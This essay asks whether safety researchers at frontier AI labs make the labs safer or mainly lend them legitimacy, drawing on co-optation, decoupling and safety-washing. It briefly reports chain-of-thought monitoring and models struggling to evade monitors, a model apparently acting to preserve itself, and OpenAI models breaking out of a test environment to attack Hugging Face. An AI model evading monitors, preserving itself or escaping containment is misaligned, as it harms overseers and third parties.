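# Do catastrophic-risk researchers inside AI labs make the labs safer, or only make them look safer?

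## Who the catastrophic-risk staff are and who criticises them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each also employs catastrophic-risk staff, people whose job, or whose reason for taking the job, is to keep AI from causing a catastrophe. They worry about mass-casualty misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a pathogen, and about people losing control of AI systems. The most extreme danger they worry about is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their critics, some of whom work at the same labs, doubt that their presence makes the labs any safer.

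### What the staff do

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The group was small until recently. In the discussion of a 2024 post, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundary.

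Much of the team's work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some of it concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Shah and Farquhar's team argued that a safety monitor can use this text on hard tasks, because the model has to write the steps down to get the task done. A common view was that monitors could not rely on the text because it often misstates how the model reached its answer. The team replied that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model does not need the text. The team's experiments supported its argument, as models that needed the reasoning struggled to evade the monitors.

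Another area of this work is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. When a model appeared to be acting to preserve itself, the interpretability team traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. This finding made the model look less dangerous, which is slight evidence against the suspicion that such teams exist to exaggerate the danger.

Other staff test models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds: those that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, those useful in cyberattacks, and those that allow AI to improve AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected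 systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model with this rating.

A safety framework, such as OpenAI's, is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Catastrophic-risk staff write much of these frameworks and keep revising them. DeepMind's team did much of the work on the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and later versions added sections on misalignment and harmful manipulation. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redoing its framework. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a guide to that policy by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three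 to six months, but it also keeps a public list of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments.

Test results then go into safety reports on particular models. DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, drew on tests of whether the model could act stealthily and understand its own situation, and on a study of how readable its reasoning was. Some of the work now starts well before a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, outlines measures to contain models in closed test environments during research, monitor them while employees use them, and guard against misuse after release.

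Team names are an unreliable way to count these staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams each look after one subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. Whether they count as a team is partly a matter of definition, but it also bears on whether anyone considers all the risks together.

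### How the work differs from moderation and from AI ethics

The labs also use the word "safety" for other work. OpenAI's safety news page lists new protections for teenagers beside Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Protecting teenagers is closer to content moderation, in which staff or software judge individual requests and answers against rules on, for example, harassment or sexual material. Moderators see many cases, each limited in scale, and can learn from their mistakes. Catastrophic-risk staff mostly prepare for events that have rarely or never happened and that could do unacceptable harm even once.

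Catastrophic-risk work overlaps with ordinary moderation. A filter that refuses questions about nerve agents works much like one that refuses abuse. DeepMind's interpretability researchers helped build probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to catch misuse in Google's live products. Anthropic makes a useful distinction in its own work between "safeguards", which stop people from using models dangerously, and alignment, which is meant to stop the models from causing harm by themselves. The overlap with moderation is almost entirely in safeguards.

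AI ethics is the research tradition centred on AI's present harms, such as bias, surveillance, exploited labour and concentrated power. An ethics team might check whether a hiring tool scores women lower, or ask how much the people who labelled the training data earned. Ethics and safety research overlap too much in their methods to be divided into the study of society and engineering. For example, developers can use the same procedure to filter hateful text or weapons instructions out of training data.

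Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would drop the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, so work on bias belongs there along with work on bioterrorism. They also document that many of the field's researchers and organisations define safety by catastrophe and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Ethics staff and catastrophic-risk staff therefore differ mainly in which harms they are responsible for, and somebody has to decide how many people work on each.

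### How the worried came to the labs

Concern about catastrophic risk from AI predates the companies' products. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and to a few academics such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most university computer scientists thought the subject fringe. In the early 2010s people who took it seriously found money, time and prestige at DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg leads its internal AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI followed in 2015. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. By 2017 he was at OpenAI, where he and Paul Christiano made up the safety team, with a third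 person about to join. According to Alexander, Amodei led a pro-safety faction there that usually lost to the business side. He and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of the managers therefore had these fears before they ran AI companies, so the safety staff are not a department that sceptical managers added for show. Those shared fears may still not restrain a company with products to sell.

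### Three charges and the people who bring them

Critics accuse the catastrophic-risk staff of three things:

- *Lending legitimacy.* By working at a lab, they give it an appearance of responsibility that its conduct has not earned.
- *Narrowing attention.* By dwelling on extinction and mass casualties, they draw companies, lawmakers and the press away from the harms AI causes now.
- *Subordination.* When their findings threaten a product or a schedule, managers override, delay or weaken those findings.

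AI ethics scholars make the charge about attention most forcefully. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects their complaints that safety researchers assign probabilities to disasters without evidence, come from a narrow set of elite backgrounds, and help companies avoid questions about copyright and surveillance. Some critics also have a grievance, because their careers suffered when they raised algorithmic harms, often at companies that now invest in work on existential risk or at least claim to care about it. They include Timnit Gebru, a critic of effective altruism (the philanthropic movement that finances much of the safety field), and Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes as calling AI existential risk a "ghost story".

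Most of those who say the labs subordinate safety are current or former insiders, and they believe the catastrophic risks are real. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). People had left labs with such warnings before, but this time key staff who stayed endorsed the view in public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

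Safety advocates outside the labs share the insiders' fears, and many of them want the labs slowed or stopped. Häggström noted in 2024 a growing feeling in the safety community that solving alignment might no longer be enough, and that somebody might also have to slow the growth of capabilities. Other advocates scrutinise the labs' written safety policies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new version of Anthropic's framework as containing almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Calls for a slowdown no longer come only from outsiders, however. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that the chief executives of frontier labs called for one in the days after Coxon's resignation.

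### Where their premises conflict

Bristow and colleagues trace the quarrel partly to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Most ethics scholars consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future, while most safety researchers think that if development continues, somebody will eventually build agents that nobody can control.

Häggström divides the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk into steps that can be disputed separately. The first is that people can build a machine vastly better than themselves at whatever it takes to seize control. The second is that developers could build it in the not too distant future. The third is that, unless they take care to align its goals with human values, it may develop quite different goals and put those ahead of human welfare. Anyone who rejects one of these steps can reject the conclusion. Häggström, who sides with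 the safety researchers, complains that ethics scholars seldom say which step they reject.

Outright dismissal has become harder to defend since then. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The survey measures only opinion. The break-in was an actual loss of control, though a very long way from extinction.

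The ethics critique does not depend on that estimate, though. Bristow and colleagues find that the two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone equally, including future generations, while ethics scholars tend to give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Someone who shares the ethics scholars' view could agree that there is a real chance of catastrophe and still want more of the money spent on preventing wrongful arrests and helping underpaid data workers.

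The three charges depend on these premises to different degrees. The charge about legitimacy can hold whether or not the extinction risk is real, because work on either a real or an imaginary danger can improve a lab's reputation. The charge about attention requires that attention or money be scarce enough for one cause to take it from another, and that the catastrophic scenarios be either improbable or less urgent than present harms. The charge about subordination assumes nearly the opposite, because overriding a safety finding is a scandal only if the finding mattered.

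The same fact can therefore support one critic's case and weaken another's. If a lab moves ten researchers from fairness to tests for bioweapons knowledge, an ethics scholar may see attention narrowing, while an insider who fears a pandemic may see the lab beginning to take its duties seriously. To an insider, the Astra rating shows that staff found a danger and that their finding had consequences, which weakens the charge of subordination. But Bristow and colleagues list making a company's technology sound powerful and attracting investment among the ways that talk of existential danger benefits the company, and announcing that a product can break into well-protected systems does some of that too.

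Alexander reckons that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by resigning. People do not usually give up that much to help a former employer with its marketing, so resignations like this are evidence against the idea that the labs' fears are a sales pitch. They also strengthen the suspicion that the labs ignore their own experts. Alexander cites them alongside Amodei's worries of 2013 and concludes that the warnings are sincere. That is a good answer to anyone who alleges a plot, but it does not rebut a milder claim in *Views on AI aren't binary*, that well-meaning people who talk about existential risk can promote corporate interests without intending to.

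### More than two camps

The clearest public clash came in March 2023, over an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The institute called on labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Ethics scholars attacked it for putting speculative risks ahead of existing harm, although they too wanted somebody to restrain the companies.

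Bristow and colleagues use the episode to argue that "ethics" and "safety" are stereotypes that do not fit people's real opinions. Both supposed camps think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. People also disagree about whether openly released models are dangerous, whether AI companies' power is undemocratic and how far anyone can steer the technology, and their answers often fit neither stereotype.

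Publication records give this some support. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 51% of authors with two or more papers had work that touched both safety and ethics. They also found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but that figure appears to leave out these mixed authors, since it follows exactly from the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if one counts only links between single-field authors. The keyword method is generous because one term from the other field can make an author "mixed". Even so, the gap looks widest between specialists, who make up about half of the regular contributors.

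Some critics belong to none of the three groups. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Petti, 2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands. Other opponents of regulation attacked former lab employees online after Coxon's resignation. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) attributes much of that campaign's reach to industry insiders and political groups. These critics think that people who fear catastrophe have too much influence over AI, whereas Coxon left Anthropic believing that they have too little.

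## What safety-washing, ethics-washing and co-optation mean

Critics who think safety staff give labs undeserved legitimacy use several terms. Safety-washing means presenting work or an organisation as making AI safer when it does little or nothing to make AI safer. Ethics-washing is the older charge that companies use ethics boards, principles or staff as a substitute for regulation or for changing their conduct. Co-optation means absorbing potential critics into an organisation in a way that protects the organisation more than it changes it. A lab can do one of these without doing the others, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

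### Co-optation

Co-optation became a standard term in sociology through Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor region. Selznick defined it as an organisation taking "new elements" into its leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). In Selznick's account, the agency won local support by giving established farming interests a say, and those interests then steered its programmes in their own favour.

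Influence can therefore run in both directions. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, which analysed five years of performance data from 500 organisations, found that outside partners can push an organisation towards serving its better-off clients. By the same mechanism, safety researchers with a real say over policy might change a lab considerably. A researcher who runs tests and writes papers but has no part in decisions falls outside Selznick's definition. But scholars of social movements use "co-optation" more loosely. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, describes it as appropriating actors and ideas to support agendas those actors did not intend, which could happen to a researcher of any rank.

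Co-optation can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a lab's managers hire an outspoken critic because they want the criticism. The critic now hears about problems early and takes them to a manager, who fixes some of them. But the critic also signs a confidentiality agreement, grows fond of colleagues and stops writing newspaper articles, so the public loses a critic.

Co-optation can also happen slowly. In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), Coy and Hedeen trace community mediation in the United States, which activists began in the late 1970s as an alternative to slow and costly courts. Over the next 25 years, mediation became an institution with close ties to those courts. Coy and Hedeen divide its co-optation into four stages, each with several steps. A lab researcher might also be co-opted too gradually to say when it began.

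*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) interprets Selznick's co-optation as a pernicious method by which leaders keep power while signalling legitimacy. Leaders can co-opt people on purpose, but a critic who alleges co-optation does not have to prove intent. Some scholars dislike the term because it passes moral judgement on activists. Guevara Fino replies that activists already think about co-optation in moral terms, because they care whether they are acting as the kind of person they want to be.

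### Decoupling

Co-optation concerns people, while the related idea of decoupling is about the gap between an organisation's official structure and what it does. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt departments, professions and policies partly because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. For example, a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may attract grants and brighter students even if its teaching gets no better. Meyer and Rowan also mention safety and pollution programmes, which organisations set up once laws and public opinion call for them.

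These official structures often get in the way of efficient work, and organisations cope by letting what they do in practice differ from the official structure. They delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid measuring results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. A safety department decoupled in this way would count the tests it ran and the papers it published, but nobody would check whether they changed any launch.

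Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find results hard to judge. A school leaver's education, for example, is harder to inspect than a car. Catastrophe prevention is also hard to judge, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the safety team did excellent work or there was no danger to begin with.

All of this can happen without cynicism. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job properly, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", since it may be the best way to get people to work hard under conflicting demands. The same assumption discourages checking. Meyer and Rowan predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection, and that outsiders will often avoid inspecting them too. They also expect organisations in the same industry to have similar official structures but quite different practices.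 The review *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* shows that later researchers still discuss this combination. If Meyer and Rowan are right, similar safety frameworks published by several labs are weak evidence that the labs behave similarly.

### How ethics-washing entered the AI debate

"Ethics-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the term for companies exaggerating their care for the environment. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner complained that policymakers and companies had begun to treat ethics as an easy alternative to government regulation. On one conference panel, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly said that the company acted ethically. The panellist took no responsibility for a scandal in which DeepMind had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people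 without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the 52-person expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, made the charge of ethics-washing famous in April 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the 52 came from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM. Industry members pushed for softer wording, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote that in the talk of "trustworthy AI", ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Metzinger was not proud of the guidelines but still judged them the best in the world on the subject.

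Metzinger soon extended the accusation to universities. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he warned that technology companies were paying for academic ethics research to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. Later that year Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, wrote that talk of "ethical AI" had served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally binding restrictions. Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, and in 2020 it dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team.

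People concerned with long-term risks also made the charge. One of Metzinger's complaints was that the guidelines ignored these risks. Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that never reached the final text, endorsed the criticism in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

*Digital ethicswashing*, a 2024 review by Schultz, Conti and Seele, describes ethics-washing as misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI when there is no substantive ethical theory, argument or application behind it, or no ethicists take part. This describes fakery, so it hardly fits a lab with dozens of working researchers. Wagner's charge could fit such a lab, because real ethicists doing real work can still serve as a substitute for regulation. Metzinger had reason to worry about this, as did Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert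 group. Their article on the Commission's later plans, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, ran under the question of whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

*The emperor is naked* makes the broader criticism that AI ethics guidelines are a way to signal allegiance to principles without acting on them. In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti responded to this kind of criticism by warning against letting it turn into a rejection of ethics itself, a habit now known as "ethics bashing".

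### Safety-washing

Some people in AI ethics were already using "safety-washing" in 2018, but the word caught on in 2022 through posts on AI safety and effective altruism forums. One precedent was a butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. The concern was that as alignment attracted money and talent, people would have more reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped with it. One start-up had just claimed that the safest route to general intelligence was its plan to train an AI model to use every software interface in the world. A lab could also choose whichever kind of safety research suited it, or build a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power.

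Greenwashing sometimes does a little good, and safety-washing might too. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels cut the laundry bill and probably save some water. A safety project can both help a lab's business and make a model somewhat safer, so evidence that a lab profits from its safety work does not show that the work fails to improve safety.

### Three questions in one accusation

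Critics who accuse a lab of washing usually treat three separate questions as one: whether anyone intends to deceive, whether outsiders come away with a false picture, and whether the lab would behave differently without its catastrophic-risk researchers. Schultz and colleagues similarly organise the research on ethics-washing by process, perception and outcome.

The answers don't always match. A manager might set up a safety team purely for show and happen to hire people who prevent a disaster. Managers might describe their safety work accurately, and customers might still conclude that the problem is solved. The staff might also believe they are making AI safer when nobody uses their work.

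| Term | Must someone intend to deceive? | Must there be a false picture? | What must be true of conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-washing | No, but the accusation usually implies it | Yes | The work makes AI little or no safer |
| Ethics-washing | No, but the accusation usually implies it | Usually | Ethics work takes the place of changed conduct or regulation |
| Decoupling | No | No | Practice does not follow the official structure |
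| Co-optation | No | No | The organisation gains more protection than it gives up in changed conduct |

Strictly, then, a lab can safety-wash by honest mistake. But almost everyone takes an accusation of greenwashing or safety-washing to imply that somebody at the company knows better, so defenders of the labs respond with evidence of sincerity, such as Amodei's worries in 2013. Sincerity has little bearing on whether the public overrates Anthropic's safety or whether the safety staff change what Anthropic does.

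The question about conduct is the hardest, because answering it requires estimating how the same lab would behave without its safety staff, facing the same competitors and laws. The staff will always look inadequate if critics compare the lab with an ideal one, and useful if defenders list everything the staff produced.

### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab publishes a sound paper on detecting when a model lies, and the marketing department cites it in an advertisement for the lab's latest model, "our safest yet". The researcher has deceived nobody. If engineers built the detector into the model and it works, the advertisement is fair, just as Google could fairly mention the DeepMind probes that catch misuse in its products. If the model doesn't use the method, the lab is safety-washing, even though the paper is accurate. Testing the model with the detector on and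 off would settle most of this. Drafts of the advertisement and any objections the researcher sent would show whether anyone knew the claim was misleading. Co-optation applies only if the researcher would otherwise have criticised the lab, and the lab gained more from losing that critic than it changed in return. To judge that, one would compare what the researcher said in public before and after joining, and find out which of their internal complaints led to changes.

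If engineers at another lab make a model much better at following instructions and the company announces an advance in alignment, this may be safety-washing. The claim has some basis, since a model that misunderstands its instructions can do damage, but a model that follows instructions better also follows a criminal's instructions better. The case involves co-optation only if the lab has also absorbed people who would have disputed the claim. A tester could compare the new model with others of the same general ability to see whether it does less harm, which is roughly the idea behind the 2024 benchmark study *Safetywashing*. If harmful errors fell only as much as the gain in ability would predict, the company has relabelled a product improvement as a safety advance. Showing that it meant to mislead would require other evidence, such as what the engineers called the project before the press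 office got involved.

Suppose a safety team finds that a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and the lab publishes the finding in full but releases the model unchanged. The report deceives nobody who reads it. Decoupling describes this best, because the lab tests for danger and then launches without regard to the result. If managers disregarded the finding to keep a launch date, it is also subordination. It becomes safety-washing if the company then advertises its testing as protection. Co-optation would apply if the team's members had given up public campaigning to raise concerns inside the lab, where managers ignore them. Launch plans from before and after the finding would show whether it changed anything, and minutes of meetings would show whether managers weighed it and had grounds for thinking the danger small. Even if the lab ignored the finding, a regulator or a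 rival lab can act on it, and then the team has made AI safer without changing its employer's conduct.

A safety team that delays one launch in ten does more than improve the lab's image, provided that the launches would otherwise have gone ahead on time. But the rate of delay doesn't show how much influence the team has. Managers may have heeded every objection, or the team may have objected to all ten launches and been overruled on nine. The delay might have lasted only a day. Engineers who know that the team can hold up a launch may also fix problems beforehand, in which case a low rate of delay is a sign of influence. A list of the team's objections, with what managers did about each, would distinguish these possibilities.

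The same lab would be safety-washing if it told the public that it released no model without the team's consent when managers had overruled the team. It could also be co-opting its critics, even if every delay was worthwhile. Suppose lawmakers dropped a bill that would have delayed three launches in ten because they were reassured by the former critics on the team. The lab would then have accepted one delay and avoided three. Evidence of this would come from the lawmakers' own account of why they dropped the bill.

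Most of the other evidence is inside the labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep and secure access to non-public information to check the companies' safety claims, so the public does not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, a lab that opens its launch records to such auditors offers some evidence against decoupling, because a decoupled organisation has the most to lose from inspection. But Meyer and Rowan also warn that organisations turn inspection into a ceremony, so an audit is stronger evidence if the auditors choose which records to see.

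### When the word fits any work a critic dislikes

Critics of greenwashing can measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of whether research makes advanced AI safer. In the forum discussions, some people objected that the term "safety-washing" would be used to attack anyone who preferred a different approach. For example, a researcher who finds the extinction arguments weak might spend years making models less biased and call that safety work, which it would be under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. Someone who fears extinction could still call it safety-washing, and an ethics scholar could say the same of research on extinction.

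Whether a lab is safety-washing depends on what it claimed for its work, whatever the critic's own priorities. A lab is safety-washing if it leads outsiders to believe that some piece of work makes AI safer in a particular respect, its evidence does not support that belief, and an outsider who saw the evidence would be noticeably less reassured. Proof that somebody knew this and went ahead would add a charge of deceit. A lab that correctly reports that its model has become less biased is not safety-washing, even if the critic cares only about extinction, but it would be if it offered the same result as a sign that it can control a superintelligence. Work that does what the lab says but addresses the wrong danger is misdirected, and a critic who thinks so should argue about priorities instead of accusing the lab of safety-washing.

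Labs can escape this test by making only vague claims. The closest thing to evidence for a statement such as "safety is our priority" is a decision in which the lab gave up money or time for safety. Some safety researchers have promoted a questionnaire in which scientists explain how their paper reduces existential risk, so that critics have specific claims to challenge. Sceptics replied that people would fill it in as a formality, and that researchers with nothing to say about safety would start making claims about it.

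Whole policies, such as safety frameworks, need a broader check, such as Wagner's distinction between "thick" and "thin" ethics. An organization with a thick approach involves outsiders early and regularly, submits to independent oversight, and explains how it made its decisions. It keeps a stable list of standards with reasons for each, does not substitute ethics for fundamental rights, and makes clear what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Stability is the criterion to watch at the labs because they often revise their frameworks. Adding a newly discovered danger to the list doesn't count against a lab, but loosening a limit just before a model would exceed it does.

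The test based on a lab's own claims is lenient towards a lab that deliberately picks an easy problem, solves it and reports the result honestly. The lab has misled nobody about that work, but it may have left a worse danger alone because dealing with it would have cost more. Finding that out would require looking at how the lab divides its people, money and computing power.

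## Does the presence of safety researchers buy a lab trust?

Outsiders seldom learn how a lab divides its people and money. They can easily learn that it employs well-known researchers who fear a catastrophe, and many critics think this alone is valuable to the company. Their argument has three premises:

1. Respected catastrophic-risk staff make a lab look responsible.
2. Looking responsible brings the lab recruits, investment or lighter regulation.
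3. The lab would have had less of these without the staff.

All three could be true of a lab that deserves its reputation. A hospital that hires excellent surgeons attracts patients, and nobody objects, because the patients get better surgery. The argument is a criticism only if the lab gets more trust than its conduct justifies, so critics also have to show that it does.

### Versions of the argument

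In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruists were driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Wired published the essay in November 2022, just after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest funders. Gebru's main example was OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others founded to build artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in pursuit of that goal, and other companies rushed to build larger models. The essay also mentions Anthropic, which called itself an "AI safety and research company" and raised $704 million in 2021, mostly from billionaires close to effective altruism.

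The essay makes a good case that people who feared extinction provided much of Anthropic's early funding. It is weaker on whether their money or their ideas caused the race. In one of Gebru's examples, OpenAI stopped users from sharing realistic generated faces, then dropped the rule after new rivals such as Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic". Ordinary competition explains that decision well enough. An effective altruist who commented on a repost of the Wired essay objected that Gebru treats safety research as captured just because its funders also invest in AI companies. Shared funders justify a closer look but don't prove that anyone steered the research. The commenter also thought the movement's best response would be to work on the harms Gebru listed.

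Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument in a 2024 paper about the beliefs behind the pursuit of general intelligence. They grouped seven of these under the acronym "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to enhance people through technology, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres trace all seven to the eugenics movement and argue that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as safety organisations while they build unsafe products and centralise power. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute, likewise describes the language of "safety" as a way to evade accountability.

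In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label "TESCREAL" is informative. The argument about trust doesn't depend on it. A researcher who has never heard of cosmism can still improve a company's reputation, and a company can use its safety team to deflect criticism whatever ideas influenced its founders. Gebru and Torres make a more useful argument about testing. They argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system intended for every purpose, because a test needs a definite use to test for. If they are right, a safety team at a lab building general-purpose models cannot provide the assurance that its presence suggests, however good its members are.

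Other critics have looked at where the researchers' standing comes from. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) builds on a study by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, held together by online forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable AI, and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the same community increasingly shapes how companies, universities, journalists and lawmakers think about AI.

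Philanthropists have helped the safety research community grow. The foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, according to AlgorithmWatch. Transformer suggests that by building their own institutions, these researchers avoided some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths. This complicates the premise that the labs' staff are "respected", because some of that respect comes from people who share their assumptions, know them socially and may hope to work with them. The respect could still be deserved, since many of the staff also publish work that sceptics can check.

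Through career advice, the reputation of safety researchers can help labs recruit for other jobs. In a forum discussion among effective altruists, one critic attacked 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, for listing vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic as jobs in AI safety. Some were for IT support or ordinary software engineering, yet the site told readers it had handpicked them to help with the world's most pressing problems. The critic called this "align-washing" and argued that the labs could use their alignment research to avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers, who would then help build more capable models. 80,000 Hours removed one listing and kept most of the others.

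Others in the discussion asked whether the critic would prefer labs with no safety staff, and pointed out that employees can become whistleblowers. That reply doesn't address the complaint about the job listings, because someone can want labs to employ safety researchers and still think a careers site shouldn't describe a job maintaining office computers as work on preventing extinction.

### Do the staff make a lab look responsible?

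The labs present their experts as a reason to trust them. De and colleagues searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "trust" and "harm", and analysed 25 documents from each company. When OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee, it named prominent safety researchers as members and said it would consult former security officials, including the retired general Paul Nakasone. De and colleagues interpret such lists of names as a way to build authority. OpenAI also wrote that more than a hundred million users relied on the work of its safety teams. In the documents, the companies wrote at length about who shares responsibility for safety, including governments and users, but were vague about who is accountable for a harm after it happens.

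This is good evidence of what the labs are trying to do, but it doesn't show whether they succeed, because De and colleagues studied the documents and not their readers. Their search terms also favoured pages about safety, so the sample can't show how much of the labs' overall publicity is about safety.

To test whether having a catastrophic-risk team makes people trust a lab more, researchers could describe the same lab to two groups, mention the team to only one, and ask both how much they trust the lab. An ordinary opinion poll is a poor substitute because trust also depends on the lab's products, its chief executive and recent news. The choice of participants also matters, because a machine-learning graduate might find a team that studies extinction reassuring, while someone who uses a chatbot to write letters might find it alarming.

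Some safety researchers cite that second reaction in their own defense. They argue that most people find fear of extinction odd, and that a company seeking goodwill could get far more of it per dollar elsewhere, for example by protecting teenagers. That is a good reason to doubt that labs hire these researchers to impress the general public. It is a weaker reason to doubt that labs hire them to impress the small audience that already takes the danger seriously, including talented engineers and some officials. A lab might reasonably value that audience's good opinion more than the public's.

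### Recruits

Anthropic, the lab that talks most about safety, has done well at attracting and keeping staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). It also found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*).

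These retention rates don't closely follow the presence of catastrophic-risk staff. OpenAI had a well-known safety team but kept only a slightly larger share of its employees than Meta, which has rarely mentioned extinction. DeepMind's rate was nearly the same as Anthropic's.

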